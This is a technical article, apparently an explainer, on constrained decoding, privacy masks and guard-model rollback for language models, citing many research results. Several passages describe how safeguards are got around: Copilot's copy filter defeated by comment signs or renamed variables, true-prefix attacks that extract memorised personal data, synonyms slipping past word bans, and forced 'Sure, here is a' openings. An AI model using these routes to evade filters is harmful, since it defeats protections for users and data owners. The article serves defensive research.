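4. Estimate the weight as (1 − ψ) / (n + 1), where ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected in step 2 and n is the number of rejections in steps 2 and 3 together.

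The first two steps produce exactly the same probabilities as a mask. Any single estimate in step 4 can be far off, but the estimates are correct on average, which is enough for sequential Monte Carlo.

The three-token example from the start shows why. The token with probability 0.6 is forbidden, so the correct weight is 0.4. If the software draws the forbidden token first, which happens 60% of the time, ψ is 0.6, n is 1 and the estimate is 0.2. If it draws a permitted token and then the forbidden one (0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time), the estimate is 0.5. If both draws are permitted (16% of the time), the estimate is 1. The average estimate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.4, which equals the correct weight.

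The method typically checks only two or three tokens per step. On a task that involved matching complex patterns, full masking took 6.91 seconds per text and was 97.8% accurate. Drawing and checking tokens, without the weights, took 0.16 seconds and was 98.0% accurate. By these averages it was about 43 times as fast, though the paper's text gives a figure of more than 50. The advantage should grow with better models, since they propose forbidden tokens less often.

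Lipkin and colleagues then tested whether the weights improved the answers, using 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The figures in brackets are seconds per example.

| Task | Unconstrained | One constrained text | Ten unconstrained texts, invalid ones discarded | Five weighted particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 52.3% (0.78) | 57.2% (1.02) | 60.9% (2.71) | 60.0% (3.02) |
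| JSON documents | 68.8% (2.35) | 77.3% (4.41) | 85.8% (6.18) | 89.8% (12.71) |
| Planning goals | 3.2% (1.07) | 18.0% (0.77) | 20.5% (4.55) | 52.8% (2.62) |
| Pattern matching | 56.2% (0.10) | 98.0% (0.16) | 78.6% (0.26) | 99.0% (0.43) |

Weighting helped most with planning goals, but the checker for that task simulated a plan known to be correct, so the constraint contained information about the answer. For database queries, discarding invalid texts worked as well as weighting and took slightly less time. It is hard to improve on a plain retry when a model often obeys the rule without help, as with most toxicity prompts.

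### Masks that look further ahead

Sequential Monte Carlo needs many particles if the easy-to-sample distribution is a poor match for the target. Ordinary masks don't account for the token limit or the probability of a valid ending. Dang and colleagues address both problems with masks when a finite-state automaton can express the rule, as it can for a ban on a list of strings.

Their first method works backwards from the token limit to find which states of the automaton can still reach a valid ending in the remaining tokens. It then blocks any token that leads to a state that can't. On a test of function calls in JSON, ordinary masking produced valid output 95.26% of the time with four particles and 95.40% with 16. The new mask reached 100% with either number. It made generation 1.10 times slower than with no constraint, compared with 1.08 times for the ordinary mask.

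The second method also estimates how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. Calculating this from the language model is infeasible, so Dang and colleagues trained a much simpler statistical model, a hidden Markov model, to approximate it. They could then combine the simpler model with the automaton and calculate the probabilities exactly. With four particles, the accuracy of the function calls was 70.5%, above the 69.7% that ordinary masking reached with 16. Dang and colleagues measured slowdowns of 3.11 to 10.2 times, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model. Training it also took a few hours on a graphics processor, once per language model. They tested function calls, database queries and sentences with required keywords, but not toxic language.

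### AdapTrack: going back when the odds fall

*AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li, Jia Li and colleagues, 2025) writes a single text and returns to an earlier token when that token's prospects get worse. Its example uses PyTorch, a machine learning library whose newer versions replaced the function `torch.matrix_rank` with `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`. A model that has written `torch.` in a program for the newer version gives the old name a probability of 57.44%, the correct new name 19.21%, and `matrix_power`, which does a different calculation, 0.20%.

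A mask permits the opening token `matrix`, because valid names such as `matrix_power` also begin with it. Once the model has written `matrix_`, the next token is `rank` with probability 99.59%, but the mask blocks it. The model then has to choose from the remaining 0.41%, so `matrix_power`, which it would almost never produce without the mask, becomes its most likely answer, with a total probability of 57.70%.

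For every partial text it has reached, AdapTrack keeps an estimate of the probability that the model would finish validly from there. The estimate starts at 1. When AdapTrack reaches a partial text, it checks all possible next tokens, sets the estimates for invalid ones to 0, and updates the estimates for that text and everything leading up to it.

In the PyTorch example, the estimate for `matrix_` falls from 1 to less than 0.0041, the probability left over after `rank`. This reduces the probability of opening with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. The software then applies the same acceptance test as AprAD, which keeps `matrix` with probability 0.55 / 60.46 ≈ 0.91%. Otherwise it chooses another opening token, most likely the first token of `linalg`.

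AprAD runs this test only after the model has drawn a forbidden token. AdapTrack runs it whenever a check finds forbidden options, even if the model hasn't drawn one. In the earlier example, where AA is banned and each token is equally likely, the check after an opening A finds that half the continuations are forbidden. The probability of that A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so AdapTrack keeps it two thirds of the time. AB, BA and BB then each have a probability of exactly 1/3, whereas AprAD gave AB a probability of 0.417. However, AdapTrack has to check the vocabulary as a mask does, so it can't use a slow detector as AprAD can.

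The table shows how often Qwen2.5 Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave the right answer. The first two tests asked for one of 419 TensorFlow functions that must be called by a longer name in version 2 of the library. The third used 1,000 real programs that call these functions. The last two are standard sets of short programming tasks.

| Test | Unconstrained | Masking | AdapTrack |
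|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, short names valid | 61.6% | 66.1% | 80.2% |
| Version 2, longer names required | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| Real programs | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| MBPP | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

The second test was designed to expose the weakness of masking, so the smaller gains on ordinary programming are a better guide to normal use. Two other models did worse on MBPP with AdapTrack than with no constraint. Li and colleagues attribute this to the type checker that served as the detector, which must have rejected some correct programs, a mistake that faithful sampling can't correct.

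On the TensorFlow tests, AdapTrack called the model about 20% more often than masking in the first setting and 60% more often in the second. Letting it go back more than two to eight tokens, depending on the test, made little difference. A streaming system could therefore get most of the benefit with a short token buffer, at least for function names. Toxic remarks may need a longer buffer because they can take shape much earlier than the word that triggers the ban.

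### The same harm in permitted words

All these methods are designed to preserve the relative probabilities of permitted texts. Suppose that, for some prompt, a model writes an insult with a listed slur 30% of the time, an equally hurtful insult without one 20% of the time, and something harmless 50% of the time. A ban that preserves the relative probabilities exactly removes the first and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.7. Harmless text rises from 50% to 71%, but the permitted insult also rises, from 20% to 29%.

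The result is worse if a user's manipulation has made harmful replies more likely. If the three probabilities are 60%, 38% and 2%, the faithful ban produces the permitted insult 95% of the time. Better sampling can't lower that figure, because it is the probability the sampler is meant to reproduce.

In the detoxification test, 28% of toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic completion, although GEN-C had excluded every listed expression. Some of these completions may have used slurs missing from the list, and Perspective may have misclassified others, but text can also be hostile without using any banned word. The same method solved every puzzle in a Sudoku test, where Ahmed and colleagues could fully define a correct answer in the constraint, which no list of words can do for a harmless sentence.

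Reducing distortion can make harmful output more useful. In the vowel test, masking often produced misspellings, while AprAD produced readable text without the missing letter. Someone who wants a dangerous recipe would prefer the readable text. AdapTrack succeeds in the PyTorch example by finding another name for the calculation the user wanted, and it could find a synonym for a banned poison in the same way. Preventing that would require a classifier that enforces a rule about meaning.

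Faithful sampling is more valuable to people who aren't trying to get around the ban. A novelist or a nurse may need sentences that come close to a listed word. Weighting or rollback distorts those sentences less than masking does, without weakening the ban.

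## Blocking personal data and insecure code before anyone sees them

Rollback works only before the output reaches a user or another program. Once a server has streamed a customer's identity number, deleting the tokens removes the number from the model's context and the KV cache, but not from the user's screen or the logs of a program that was reading the stream. Similarly, if a payment service has moved money in response to a model's tool call, rollback erases only the model's record of the payment, so the model may pay again.

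Masking avoids this because a token with zero probability never enters the stream. This is the strongest argument for masking, though it applies more to streamed text than to tool calls. A server normally runs a tool only after the model has finished writing the call, since a partial call, such as half of a payment instruction, is useless. The software can therefore check the whole call first, and delete and resample it if it breaks a rule. Streamed text has no such pause unless the operator adds a token buffer that delays the display.

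### A mask for identity numbers and card numbers

*Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, uses a mask to close the gap that common privacy filters leave during streaming. Tools such as Microsoft's Presidio look for personal data in text that already exists and cover it up, so a user may read a number before the tool removes it. The paper's method works during generation:

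1. The software keeps a rolling window of the text that the model has just generated.
2. It checks the window against regular expressions for e-mail addresses, US Social Security numbers, credit card numbers and IP addresses, which identify devices on a network.
3. When it detects one of these patterns, it masks every token that would extend the match.

The method needs no retraining or other change to the model. The paper tests it on an artificial set of personal data with 14 labels, using three kinds of request: contextual rewrites, queries in the format of a record, and the true-prefix attack, which gives the model the exact text that came before the personal data in its training documents. The abstract reports "substantial leakage reduction with competitive latency overhead" but gives no figure for either, so an operator cannot compare the method with an ordinary detector and a short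 buffer.

The abstract also claims "provable privacy guarantees". A mask can guarantee that the output never contains a complete match for a pattern. How much privacy this gives depends on how much of the number the user has seen when the mask acts.

### At which digit does a number become recognizable?

A Social Security number has nine digits in groups of three, two and four, such as 123-45-6789. The first three digits could begin almost anything, and "123-45" could still be the start of a US telephone number, whose second group has three digits. The second hyphen rules this out, but by then the model has written five of the nine digits.

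If the mask blocks that hyphen, the five digits stay on the screen. If it waits until only the last digit is missing, eight digits do. Card numbers are worse. Blocking only the last digit protects nothing, because it is a checksum that anyone can calculate from the others. The calculation doubles every second digit, starting with the first, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and then adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. In 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that payment companies publish for testing, the first 15 digits contribute 8 + 7 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 29, so the last digit has to be 1.

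| Character that the mask blocks | Text already on the screen | Numbers that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Second hyphen of a Social Security number | 123-45 | About 10,000 |
| Last digit of a Social Security number | 123-45-678 | 10 |
| Last digit of a card number | 4111 1111 1111 111 | 1 |

An e-mail address becomes recognizable at the @ sign, but by then the model has already emitted the part before it, which is often a person's full name. If masking starts only at the dot after "jane.doe@gmail", the reader can fill in the rest.

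The mask could act earlier, for example by blocking every digit after "Social Security number:", so that none of the number appears on the screen. But this would also block the 9 in "Social Security number: 9 digits, issued by..." and would miss a number introduced in some other way. An operator can also hold back any text that might be the start of a match. The delay is short, because the longest of these numbers takes 19 characters with its spaces. With that buffer, however, the software could equally well detect the complete number and roll back before anyone sees it. Masking loses much of its advantage here because it cannot remove digits emitted before it acts.

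The window must also include the end of the prompt. In a true-prefix attack, the prompt might already contain "123-45-", so the model only has to write "6789". A window limited to generated text would contain only those four digits, which match no pattern.

After the mask blocks a token, the model still has to write something, so it may put a space where the hyphen should be or spell out the remaining digits as words, much as it wrote "unches" when it couldn't use the letter I. The operator can make the hyphens optional in the pattern, but then the pattern also matches every nine-digit order number.

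### Personal data without a fixed format

Pattern matching works poorly on names, job titles and medical histories. *CAMP* (2026), which proposes a privacy filter for long conversations, describes existing detectors as effective on well-formatted data but limited when identifying details are implicit or depend on context. For example, the phrase "the only cardiologist in the village" may identify someone as surely as a card number does.

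Many filters add named entity recognition, which uses a trained model to find names of people, places and organizations. Its accuracy depends on the surrounding words. After "I spoke to Jordan", the next word may show whether Jordan is a person or a government. A mask applies before the model writes "Jordan", so it must block the word everywhere or risk letting a person's name through. A detector that buffers a few words can use the context that follows, then roll back if Jordan is a person.

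Even a detector that waits may look at too little text. Presidio checks each message separately and keeps no record between them, according to *CAMP*. A model could reveal someone's employer in one answer, their age in the next and their street in a third, and each answer might pass the check.

Operators can also remove personal data before the model receives it. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four designs on résumés, from regular expressions alone to combinations with named entity recognition. The trained entity recognizers can find names that nobody listed in advance, but they take more processor time and several seconds to load. The comparison also measures how many ordinary business terms survive, because a filter can score well on leakage by deleting too much. Redacting the input stops the model from copying personal data out of a document, but it doesn't affect data the model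 memorized in training. It also fails when the task requires the data, such as writing a letter to a named customer.

An output check has to cover the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) studies how personal data from the prompt resurfaces in that reasoning, and compares hand-written rules, two kinds of trained detector and a language model as a judge. Some serving software may turn constraints off during reasoning by default. If users or other programs can read the reasoning, masking only the final answer leaves the data exposed.

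*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) limits how much sensitive tokens in the prompt can influence the model's output, instead of blocking particular strings. The limit therefore also covers paraphrases, which a pattern can't match. It also makes the output less useful when the answer depends on those tokens.

### MemFree: blocking memorized text

A mask can block particular strings instead of enforcing a format. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces one called MemFree decoding, designed to stop models from copying their training data. Each time the model proposes a token, the software checks whether that token and the nine before it appear in sequence in the training data. If they do, it removes the token and draws another.

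Ippolito and colleagues chose token masking over rejection sampling, which they call retroactive censoring, for two reasons. When a model is very confident in a memorized passage, it keeps producing that passage when resampled and may never return anything else. Also, a check for an exact copy of the whole output misses an answer that copies for a while and then diverges.

MemFree uses a Bloom filter because searching hundreds of gigabytes of training text for every token would be far too slow. The filter is a compact data structure that sometimes reports a sequence as present when it isn't, but never misses a stored one. For the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, storing every ten-token sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes, so the researchers kept only sequences that occurred at least ten times, which took 1.6 gigabytes. Repeated text is the most likely to be memorized,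 but a private address may appear on just one web page, and the filter in the experiment would not have contained it.

The researchers tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion parameters. Each prompt was a 50-token passage from the Pile, and the model wrote the next 50 tokens. The mask made the continuations much less similar to the originals. Their BLEU scores, which measure overlapping wording from 0 to 1, stayed around 0.6 for every model size. The researchers counted a score above 0.75 as approximate copying.

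Some continuations remained close to the original, as expected when the mask has to change so few tokens. The prompt comes from the training data, so the first new token would complete a known ten-token sequence, and the mask replaces it. The next nine tokens can match the original exactly, because any ten-token sequence ending on one of them includes the replacement. The eleventh token has to change again. A 50-token continuation can therefore pass with only five tokens replaced.

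Many of the failures were lists of numbers. In ordinary prose, replacing a word can change the rest of the sentence, but changing one number in a list may have little effect on the next. This matters for privacy because a telephone number often takes fewer than ten tokens. If the training data contains "Call Maria at the office on 555-0142", a mask that prevents an exact copy of the sentence can still let the model write "Call Maria at her office on 555-0142", which includes the full number.

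### Why stopping exact copies doesn't ensure privacy

Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in a commercial product, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. When they gave Copilot the opening of a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, it correctly stopped. When they put a comment sign before each line or gave the variables French names, it reproduced the whole algorithm. Copilot's output also got past the filter without such prompts when it differed from the public code in capitalization or spacing, or contained small mistakes.

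This wasn't specific to code. GPT-3 and PaLM often continued famous speeches, song lyrics and software licences even when the prompt was entirely in lower case or had doubled spaces. An exact-match filter would have missed much of that output.

The researchers therefore concluded that blocking exact copies is necessary but not sufficient. They also argued that earlier studies had underestimated memorization by counting only exact copies. In the worst case, counting close copies too doubled the number of memorized passages. They warned that their BLEU threshold only roughly approximates human judgement, and that a filter based on it could block a lot of legitimate text.

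Later work supports the conclusion but doesn't settle what should replace exact matching. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites MemFree as a warning that a defence can pass surface-level tests without protecting privacy. In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuits, or groups of connected model components, that produce memorized personal data, and found that these circuits persist after developers apply existing defences. Editing the circuits reduced the share of personal data an attacker could recover by up to 65%. Combining the edits with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the model, cut the share that still leaked to as little as 0.01%.

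A mask leaves these circuits unchanged, so the personal data stays in the model, and the mask blocks only the forms of it that someone anticipated. An operator can reasonably use the mask as a last check, but its perfect score on exact copies is not enough evidence of privacy on its own.

### Turning security rules into required and forbidden strings

Insecure code is a similar target because some vulnerabilities depend on a few recognizable strings. For example, Python's `yaml.load` function can run commands hidden in a file if the programmer chooses an unsafe setting, while `yaml.safe_load` reads only plain data. A rule could forbid `yaml.load` and require `yaml.safe_load`.

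*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) was an early test of this idea. For each programming task, it expresses the security rules as key phrases that the program should or should not contain. Each phrase usually takes several tokens, so blocking a forbidden one raises the same problems as blocking emoji and slurs.

Required phrases are harder to enforce than forbidden ones when a method works from left to right. A missing `yaml.safe_load` doesn't break the rule until the program ends, because the phrase could still appear on the next line. One of the paper's methods avoids this by generating all the tokens together. It starts with a rough version of the program and repeatedly adjusts every position, using a score for the whole program that combines fluency with the required and forbidden phrases. Because the score balances the phrases against fluency, it doesn't guarantee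 that a forbidden phrase is excluded, as masking its tokens would.

The paper also changed how researchers measure success. Earlier work often checked only whether generated code was secure, so an empty program would pass. The new measure, secure-pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt is both secure and correct. Constrained decoding did better on this measure than prefix tuning, which trains a small set of extra inputs to steer a model towards secure code. Prefix tuning had looked stronger when researchers measured security alone.

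The comparison used models that are now old, and the approach requires someone to know which phrases make a particular task safe. That knowledge is realistic for well-known mistakes, but many vulnerabilities come from how separate parts of a program interact. For example, a correctly written check that a user owns an account doesn't protect the account if it runs after the code that empties it.

Insecure code can easily satisfy a rule that requires or forbids particular strings. A required phrase can appear in a comment, where it has no effect, and a program can build the name of a forbidden function from two harmless halves and then call it. A detector that analyses the finished program can catch some of these cases, and checking this late does no harm as long as nobody runs the code first.

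### Web API calls with and without constraints

An API specification provides more information for a mask than a list of risky phrases does, because it defines every legal request. Maninger and colleagues translated such specifications into regular expressions for requests to online services. A request combines a method (such as GET to read data or DELETE to remove it), a web address and a set of arguments, and the constraints follow that order. Once the model has written the method, the mask allows only addresses that accept it. Once the address is complete, the mask allows only the arguments defined for that address and values of the right type, and blocks the closing bracket until every required argument is present.

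They tested 24 open models on 395 artificial tasks for Asana, Slack and two Google services, and on 28 tasks taken from real programs. The models either wrote the whole call or received the correct method and address and filled in the arguments. Without constraints, the averages were:

| Task | Correct calls | Calls that used something undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, whole call | 13% | 31% |
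| Artificial, arguments only | 26% | 39% |
| Real programs, whole call | 47% | 29% |
| Real programs, arguments only | 55% | 20% |

"Undefined" means that the model invented a method and address when it wrote the whole call, or an argument when it wrote only part of the call. Spelling mistakes also count. Constraints reduced both kinds of error to zero.

The 209% and 143% gains in correct calls mentioned earlier are large partly because the starting rates on the artificial tasks were low. Applying those gains to the averages in the table would give about 40% for whole calls and 63% for arguments, so many legal calls would still do the wrong thing. The open models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 58% of whole calls right without constraints. Newer models should do better, but a higher success rate doesn't guarantee that a model never invents an argument.

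Putting the relevant documentation in the prompt raised correctness by 113% for whole calls but lowered it by 3% when the model only had to fill in arguments, because the models started adding optional arguments that the task didn't need. Documentation helps a model choose the right request, but it only made invented calls less common, whereas the mask prevents them. With documentation and the mask together, correctness rose by 332% for whole calls and 111% for arguments.

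The constraints were hard to write because they had to handle details such as a quotation mark inside quoted text, which must not count as the end of that text. Maninger and colleagues report that model output got through loopholes of this kind, even though no user in these tests was trying to break the rules. When a mask blocks the most likely continuation, the most likely remaining option is often one the rule's author forgot. The researchers wrote 125 test cases with permitted and forbidden code, and an operator who relies on a mask for safety would need at least as many.

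The gap between legal and correct calls also appears in models that don't write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, so masking each position separately can still produce invalid output. For example, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, so a period is allowed in either position, and the model can write "..". Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, solve this by sampling all the positions jointly from the combinations that the rule allows, so every output has a valid form. On a standard test of function calls, their method raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, an open diffusion model, from 63.9% to 71.5%, which means more than a quarter of the calls were still wrong.

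### A valid call can still do harm

One task in the Asana test is to save project 778899 as a template and make it public to its team. Other project numbers have the same format, so a mask that checks only the format would allow a call that shares the wrong project. It would also allow a call that makes project 778899 public when nobody had asked for that. Both calls follow the specification, which describes what the service accepts, not what the user wants.

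A mask can enforce some safety rules. An operator can remove every DELETE request from the specification before generating the constraints, so that the model can't write one. A pattern can limit a payment to three digits, or a recipient to addresses within the company. These limits hold whatever the prompt contains, but the service should enforce them too, because the mask restricts only calls generated with it.

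Other rules depend on facts that change. Whether a payment is safe may depend on the account balance, whether the invoice is genuine and whether someone has already paid it. Software can check these facts once the call is complete but before it runs, and can also require a person's approval for an irreversible action. If the check fails, rollback discards a few tokens.

A series of calls can do harm even if each one would pass by itself. For example, a user may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send e-mail, but the model does harm if it copies the file into an e-mail. By the time the software can check the second call, the first has already run, and deleting its result from the context would also remove the evidence needed to judge the second.

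A user-supplied constraint can also steer a model towards unsafe output, so operators should treat it with the same suspicion as any other user input.

The largest gap in most specifications is the free-text field. The body of an e-mail or the description of a calendar event can be any string, so the mask allows the model to write anything there. A pattern can still match card numbers in that text, but it can't reliably detect a threat to the recipient or instructions for making a poison.

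## Judging meaning with a guard model and rollback

To catch threats or dangerous instructions in free text, an operator needs a guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether text is unsafe. Guard models suit rollback better than masking because they usually have to read a passage before they can judge it.

### Why a mask can't express "no dangerous instructions"

"Heat the mixture gently and keep the lid on" is harmless in a soup recipe but may be a vital step in making a poison. No token in the sentence is dangerous by itself, so a static mask has nothing to block. The harm depends on the request and the rest of the answer.

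In theory, a guard could still produce a mask. At each step, the software would add every candidate token to the text, run the guard on each result and block the candidates with high risk scores. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents an open guard model that scores 2,705 tokens per second on one H100 processor while monitoring 64 responses at once. At that rate, scoring 100,000 candidates would take 37 seconds for each token the language model writes, compared with 0.37 milliseconds for scoring only the token it chose.

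Some methods reduce this computation. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes one, ShieldHead, which attaches a small classifier to the model's output layer and removes high-risk candidates at every step. But even an efficient mask has trouble judging meaning, because one more token rarely changes the classifier's verdict. If the model is about to explain how to make a poison, "Heat", "Add" and "First" probably all look equally safe.

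To block the right candidate, the mask would need the probability that each one leads to unsafe text later. This is 1 − c(x), where c(x) is, as before, the probability that the model finishes within the rule. A guard model can learn a rough estimate of it. According to Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the guard Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained on partial responses, each labeled with the share of several generated continuations that became unsafe. Generating the continuations takes a lot of compute, but only during training. The trained guard can then check the tokens that the model draws.

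### How CARE rolls back

Researchers were already combining rollback with safety judgements in 2023. *RAIN* (2023) treated a response as a tree of short token sequences and alternated between searching forward and going back, without retraining the model. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, designed a method for streamed text, with a token buffer that hides the most recent b tokens from the user:

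1. As the model writes new tokens, the oldest ones leave the buffer and appear on the user's screen.
2. After every b/2 new tokens, the guard reads the user's request and the whole response so far, including the hidden part.
3. If the guard classifies the response as unsafe, the software deletes all b tokens in the buffer, along with their entries in the KV cache.
4. The software changes how the model continues, generates b new tokens and runs the guard again.
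5. If the guard rejects the new text too, the software repeats steps 3 and 4, up to N times. After N failures, it lets the model carry on.

The main tests used a buffer of 40 tokens, a check every 20 tokens and up to five retries. With these settings, the guard checks every token twice before the user sees it. At the second check, it can also read the 20 to 39 tokens that follow.

### When the harm begins before the buffer

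Rollback can remove a whole violation only if the guard detects it while its first token is still hidden. With a 40-token buffer, rollback always removes the whole violation if detection takes no more than 20 further tokens. If detection takes between 21 and 39, the result depends on when the next check runs.

Suppose dangerous instructions start at token 61, but the guard doesn't flag them until the check at token 120. The buffer then holds tokens 81 to 120. The software deletes those, but tokens 61 to 80 are already on the user's screen. They also remain in the model's context, so every retry starts partway through the instructions.

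Figures from *SentGuard* (2026), a guard that checks text sentence by sentence, suggest that 40 tokens is often enough to detect an unsafe response. On BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses for testing safety, it read an average of 26.69% of an unsafe response before flagging it, and stopping there saved an average of 64.08 tokens. These averages imply that it flagged responses after about 23 tokens. On WildGuardTest, another collection, it read only 4.67%, but the responses were longer, so the same calculation gives about 22 tokens.

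Some detections can come late despite these averages. Of the unsafe responses that the guard in *PGuard* (2026) detected, it flagged 92.3% within the first 20% of their tokens. But 20% of a 400-token response is 80 tokens, twice the length of the buffer.

CARE's guard can also be slow to detect harm. It is a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained to classify harmful responses, and its instructions include the rule that "vague or very short instances do not count". This rule makes sense for grading finished responses, but during generation the first line of a dangerous recipe may pass as too short to count and leave the buffer before the guard has enough text to reject it.

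A fixed rollback distance can also cut a sentence in half. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) instead rolls back to the end of the previous claim, which it locates by checking when a full stop or line break becomes likely. The next attempt then starts with a new claim, but any earlier claim that led to the harm stays in the text.

Kang and colleagues also state a theorem that their rollback reproduces the target distribution, provided the software doesn't use its special method for escaping repeated failures. The earlier AA example seems to contradict this. If each letter is a claim, and the guard accepts an opening A but rejects AA, the software keeps returning to the point just after the first A until the model writes B. AB then gets a probability of 1/2 instead of its target of 1/3, as it does with a mask.

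### What to change before trying again

Hu and colleagues tested their method on BeaverTails prompts with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They compared plain resampling with three ways of changing the next attempt.

**Contrastive decoding** replaces each token's logit z in the main model with z − αu, where u is the token's logit in an unsafe model and α sets the strength of the subtraction. The unsafe model was an uncensored version of the same Qwen model, with a prompt to obey every command.

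**Args decoding** runs the guard on each of the ten most likely tokens and raises each token's logit in proportion to its safety score. It excludes all other tokens.

**Self-criticism**, which Hu and colleagues call introspection, changes the text that the model continues. The software gives the model the request and the model's own response, then prompts it to write a brief reflection starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The software puts this reflection into the empty buffer, and the model continues from there.

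The table compares these methods at their strongest settings. "Every token" means that the software applied the method throughout, without rollback.

| Method | Harmful responses | Quality | Average wait, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.28% | – | – |
| Contrastive decoding, every token | 6.55% | 0.01 | – |
| Args decoding, every token | 11.59% | 53.12 | – |
| Rollback and plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
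| Rollback and contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Rollback and Args decoding | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Rollback and self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

The quality score is based on how often GPT-4o preferred a response to one it had written itself. A small model scoring above 50 is surprising, so the scores are more useful for comparing the methods than for judging how good the responses were.

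Contrastive decoding on every token made the responses almost worthless, probably because the two models usually agree on harmless text. If their logits match and α is 1, the subtraction leaves 0 for every token, so the whole vocabulary becomes equally likely. Rollback limits the damage to passages the guard has flagged. It also removed more of the harm, because the guard could reject a bad replacement.

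### Why plain resampling often repeats the harm

Plain resampling with up to five retries reduced the rate of harmful responses only from 12.28% to 10.06%. Hu and colleagues also tested a version that rolled back once and then finished the response without further checks. With plain resampling, this version's harmful response rate was 10.72%, so most of the improvement came from a single retry.

Retrying doesn't change the prompt or the text that has left the buffer. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) explains that safety training often works mainly through the first few tokens of a response, where the model might write "I cannot". If the response starts with "Sure" instead, the model tends to continue with the harmful answer. A rollback in the middle of that answer can't change how it started. If the model has a 95% chance of writing something harmful from that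 point, there is a 74% chance (0.95⁶) that the first attempt and all five retries will be harmful.

After self-criticism, changing direction is the natural way to continue. Starting the buffer with the apology alone reduced the harmful rate to 6.09%, and asking for a reflection without the apology reduced it to 5.79%. Using both reduced it to 4.53%. Opening with "...wait" gave a similar rate, 4.44%, so the exact wording seems to matter little.

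Hu and colleagues describe the rollback as invisible to the user, but the apology is part of the response. In one of their examples, a user asks how to find out where a girl lives, and the answer contains three apologies.

*Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) describes a method that corrects a response without deleting earlier text. When a detector flags the response, the software replaces the latest token with a hidden sentence telling the model to correct itself. It then copies the last few visible tokens after that sentence so that the visible text continues smoothly.

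Fonseca and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. When they made the model start its answers to harmful requests with phrases such as "Sure, here is a", the hidden sentence reduced unsafe responses from 55.4% to 25.0%. On an uncensored version of the model, the rate fell only from 82.7% to 72.3%. In a separate test, the detector found 97% of unsafe responses, so most of the remaining failures probably came from the correction. A model with little safety training may have no safer answer to return to.

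Wang and colleagues use a small model, trained to recover from a harmful start, to propose tokens for a large one. When the two models' predictions diverge, the software adds the small model's top-ranked tokens to the available choices. This changes only later text, so it needs no rollback, but any harmful opening stays on the screen.

### Why more retries stop helping

An invented example shows why retries have a limit. Suppose 12% of prompts produce a harmful first attempt. For two thirds of these (8% of all prompts), each retry has a 50% chance of failing. For the rest (4% of all prompts), every retry fails. After N retries, the percentage of harmful responses is:

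8 × 0.5^N + 4

| Retries | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 5 | 4.25% |
| 20 | 4.00% |

Retries quickly reduce the first term but never change the second. To reduce the second term, the software has to change something else, such as the instruction it gives the model or the point from which it restarts.

Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with self-criticism. Raising the retry limit as high as 28 left the harmful rate at about 4.5%. With one retry but a larger buffer, the rate fell to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens. With a larger buffer, rollback can reach a point before the harm began, so a prompt that failed every retry with a short buffer may get a safe response. However, quality fell gradually as the wait increased.

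Hu and colleagues measured the wait in tokens as b × (1 + r), where b is the buffer size and r is the number of retries for that response. With a 40-token buffer, the wait is 40 tokens for a response that needs no rollback and 240 for one that needs five retries. At 50 tokens per second, that is 0.8 or 4.8 seconds. Self-criticism's average of 57.06 tokens corresponds to 0.43 retries per response, compared with 0.65 for plain resampling. The measure leaves out the time the guard takes to run.

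The best result had an average wait of 120 tokens. The largest buffer in that test was 60 tokens, so the formula implies an average of one rollback per response. Either the software intervened in almost every answer, or the limit of one retry applied to each passage separately. The paper also gives the buffer size in the retry test as 20 tokens in one place and 40 in another. If it was 20, the extra retries were tested with less text than the larger buffers held. Larger buffers should still help with harm that starts early, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

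The version with a single rollback has the shortest wait, about 40 tokens, because it makes no further checks after rolling back and can show the replacement text immediately. With contrastive decoding at full strength, it also had a lower rate of harmful responses than the full method (3.54% compared with 4.57%), though quality fell to 45.41. At three-quarters strength, its rate was higher (9.57% compared with 7.32%). The single rollback therefore depends on a strong intervention, since no later check would catch a bad replacement.

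### Stopping instead of rolling back

CARE lets the response continue after the last failed retry, so it doesn't guarantee even that the guard model will classify the output as safe. Hu and colleagues suggest refusing at that point instead. In the invented example, the 4.25% of responses that are still harmful after five retries would become refusals.

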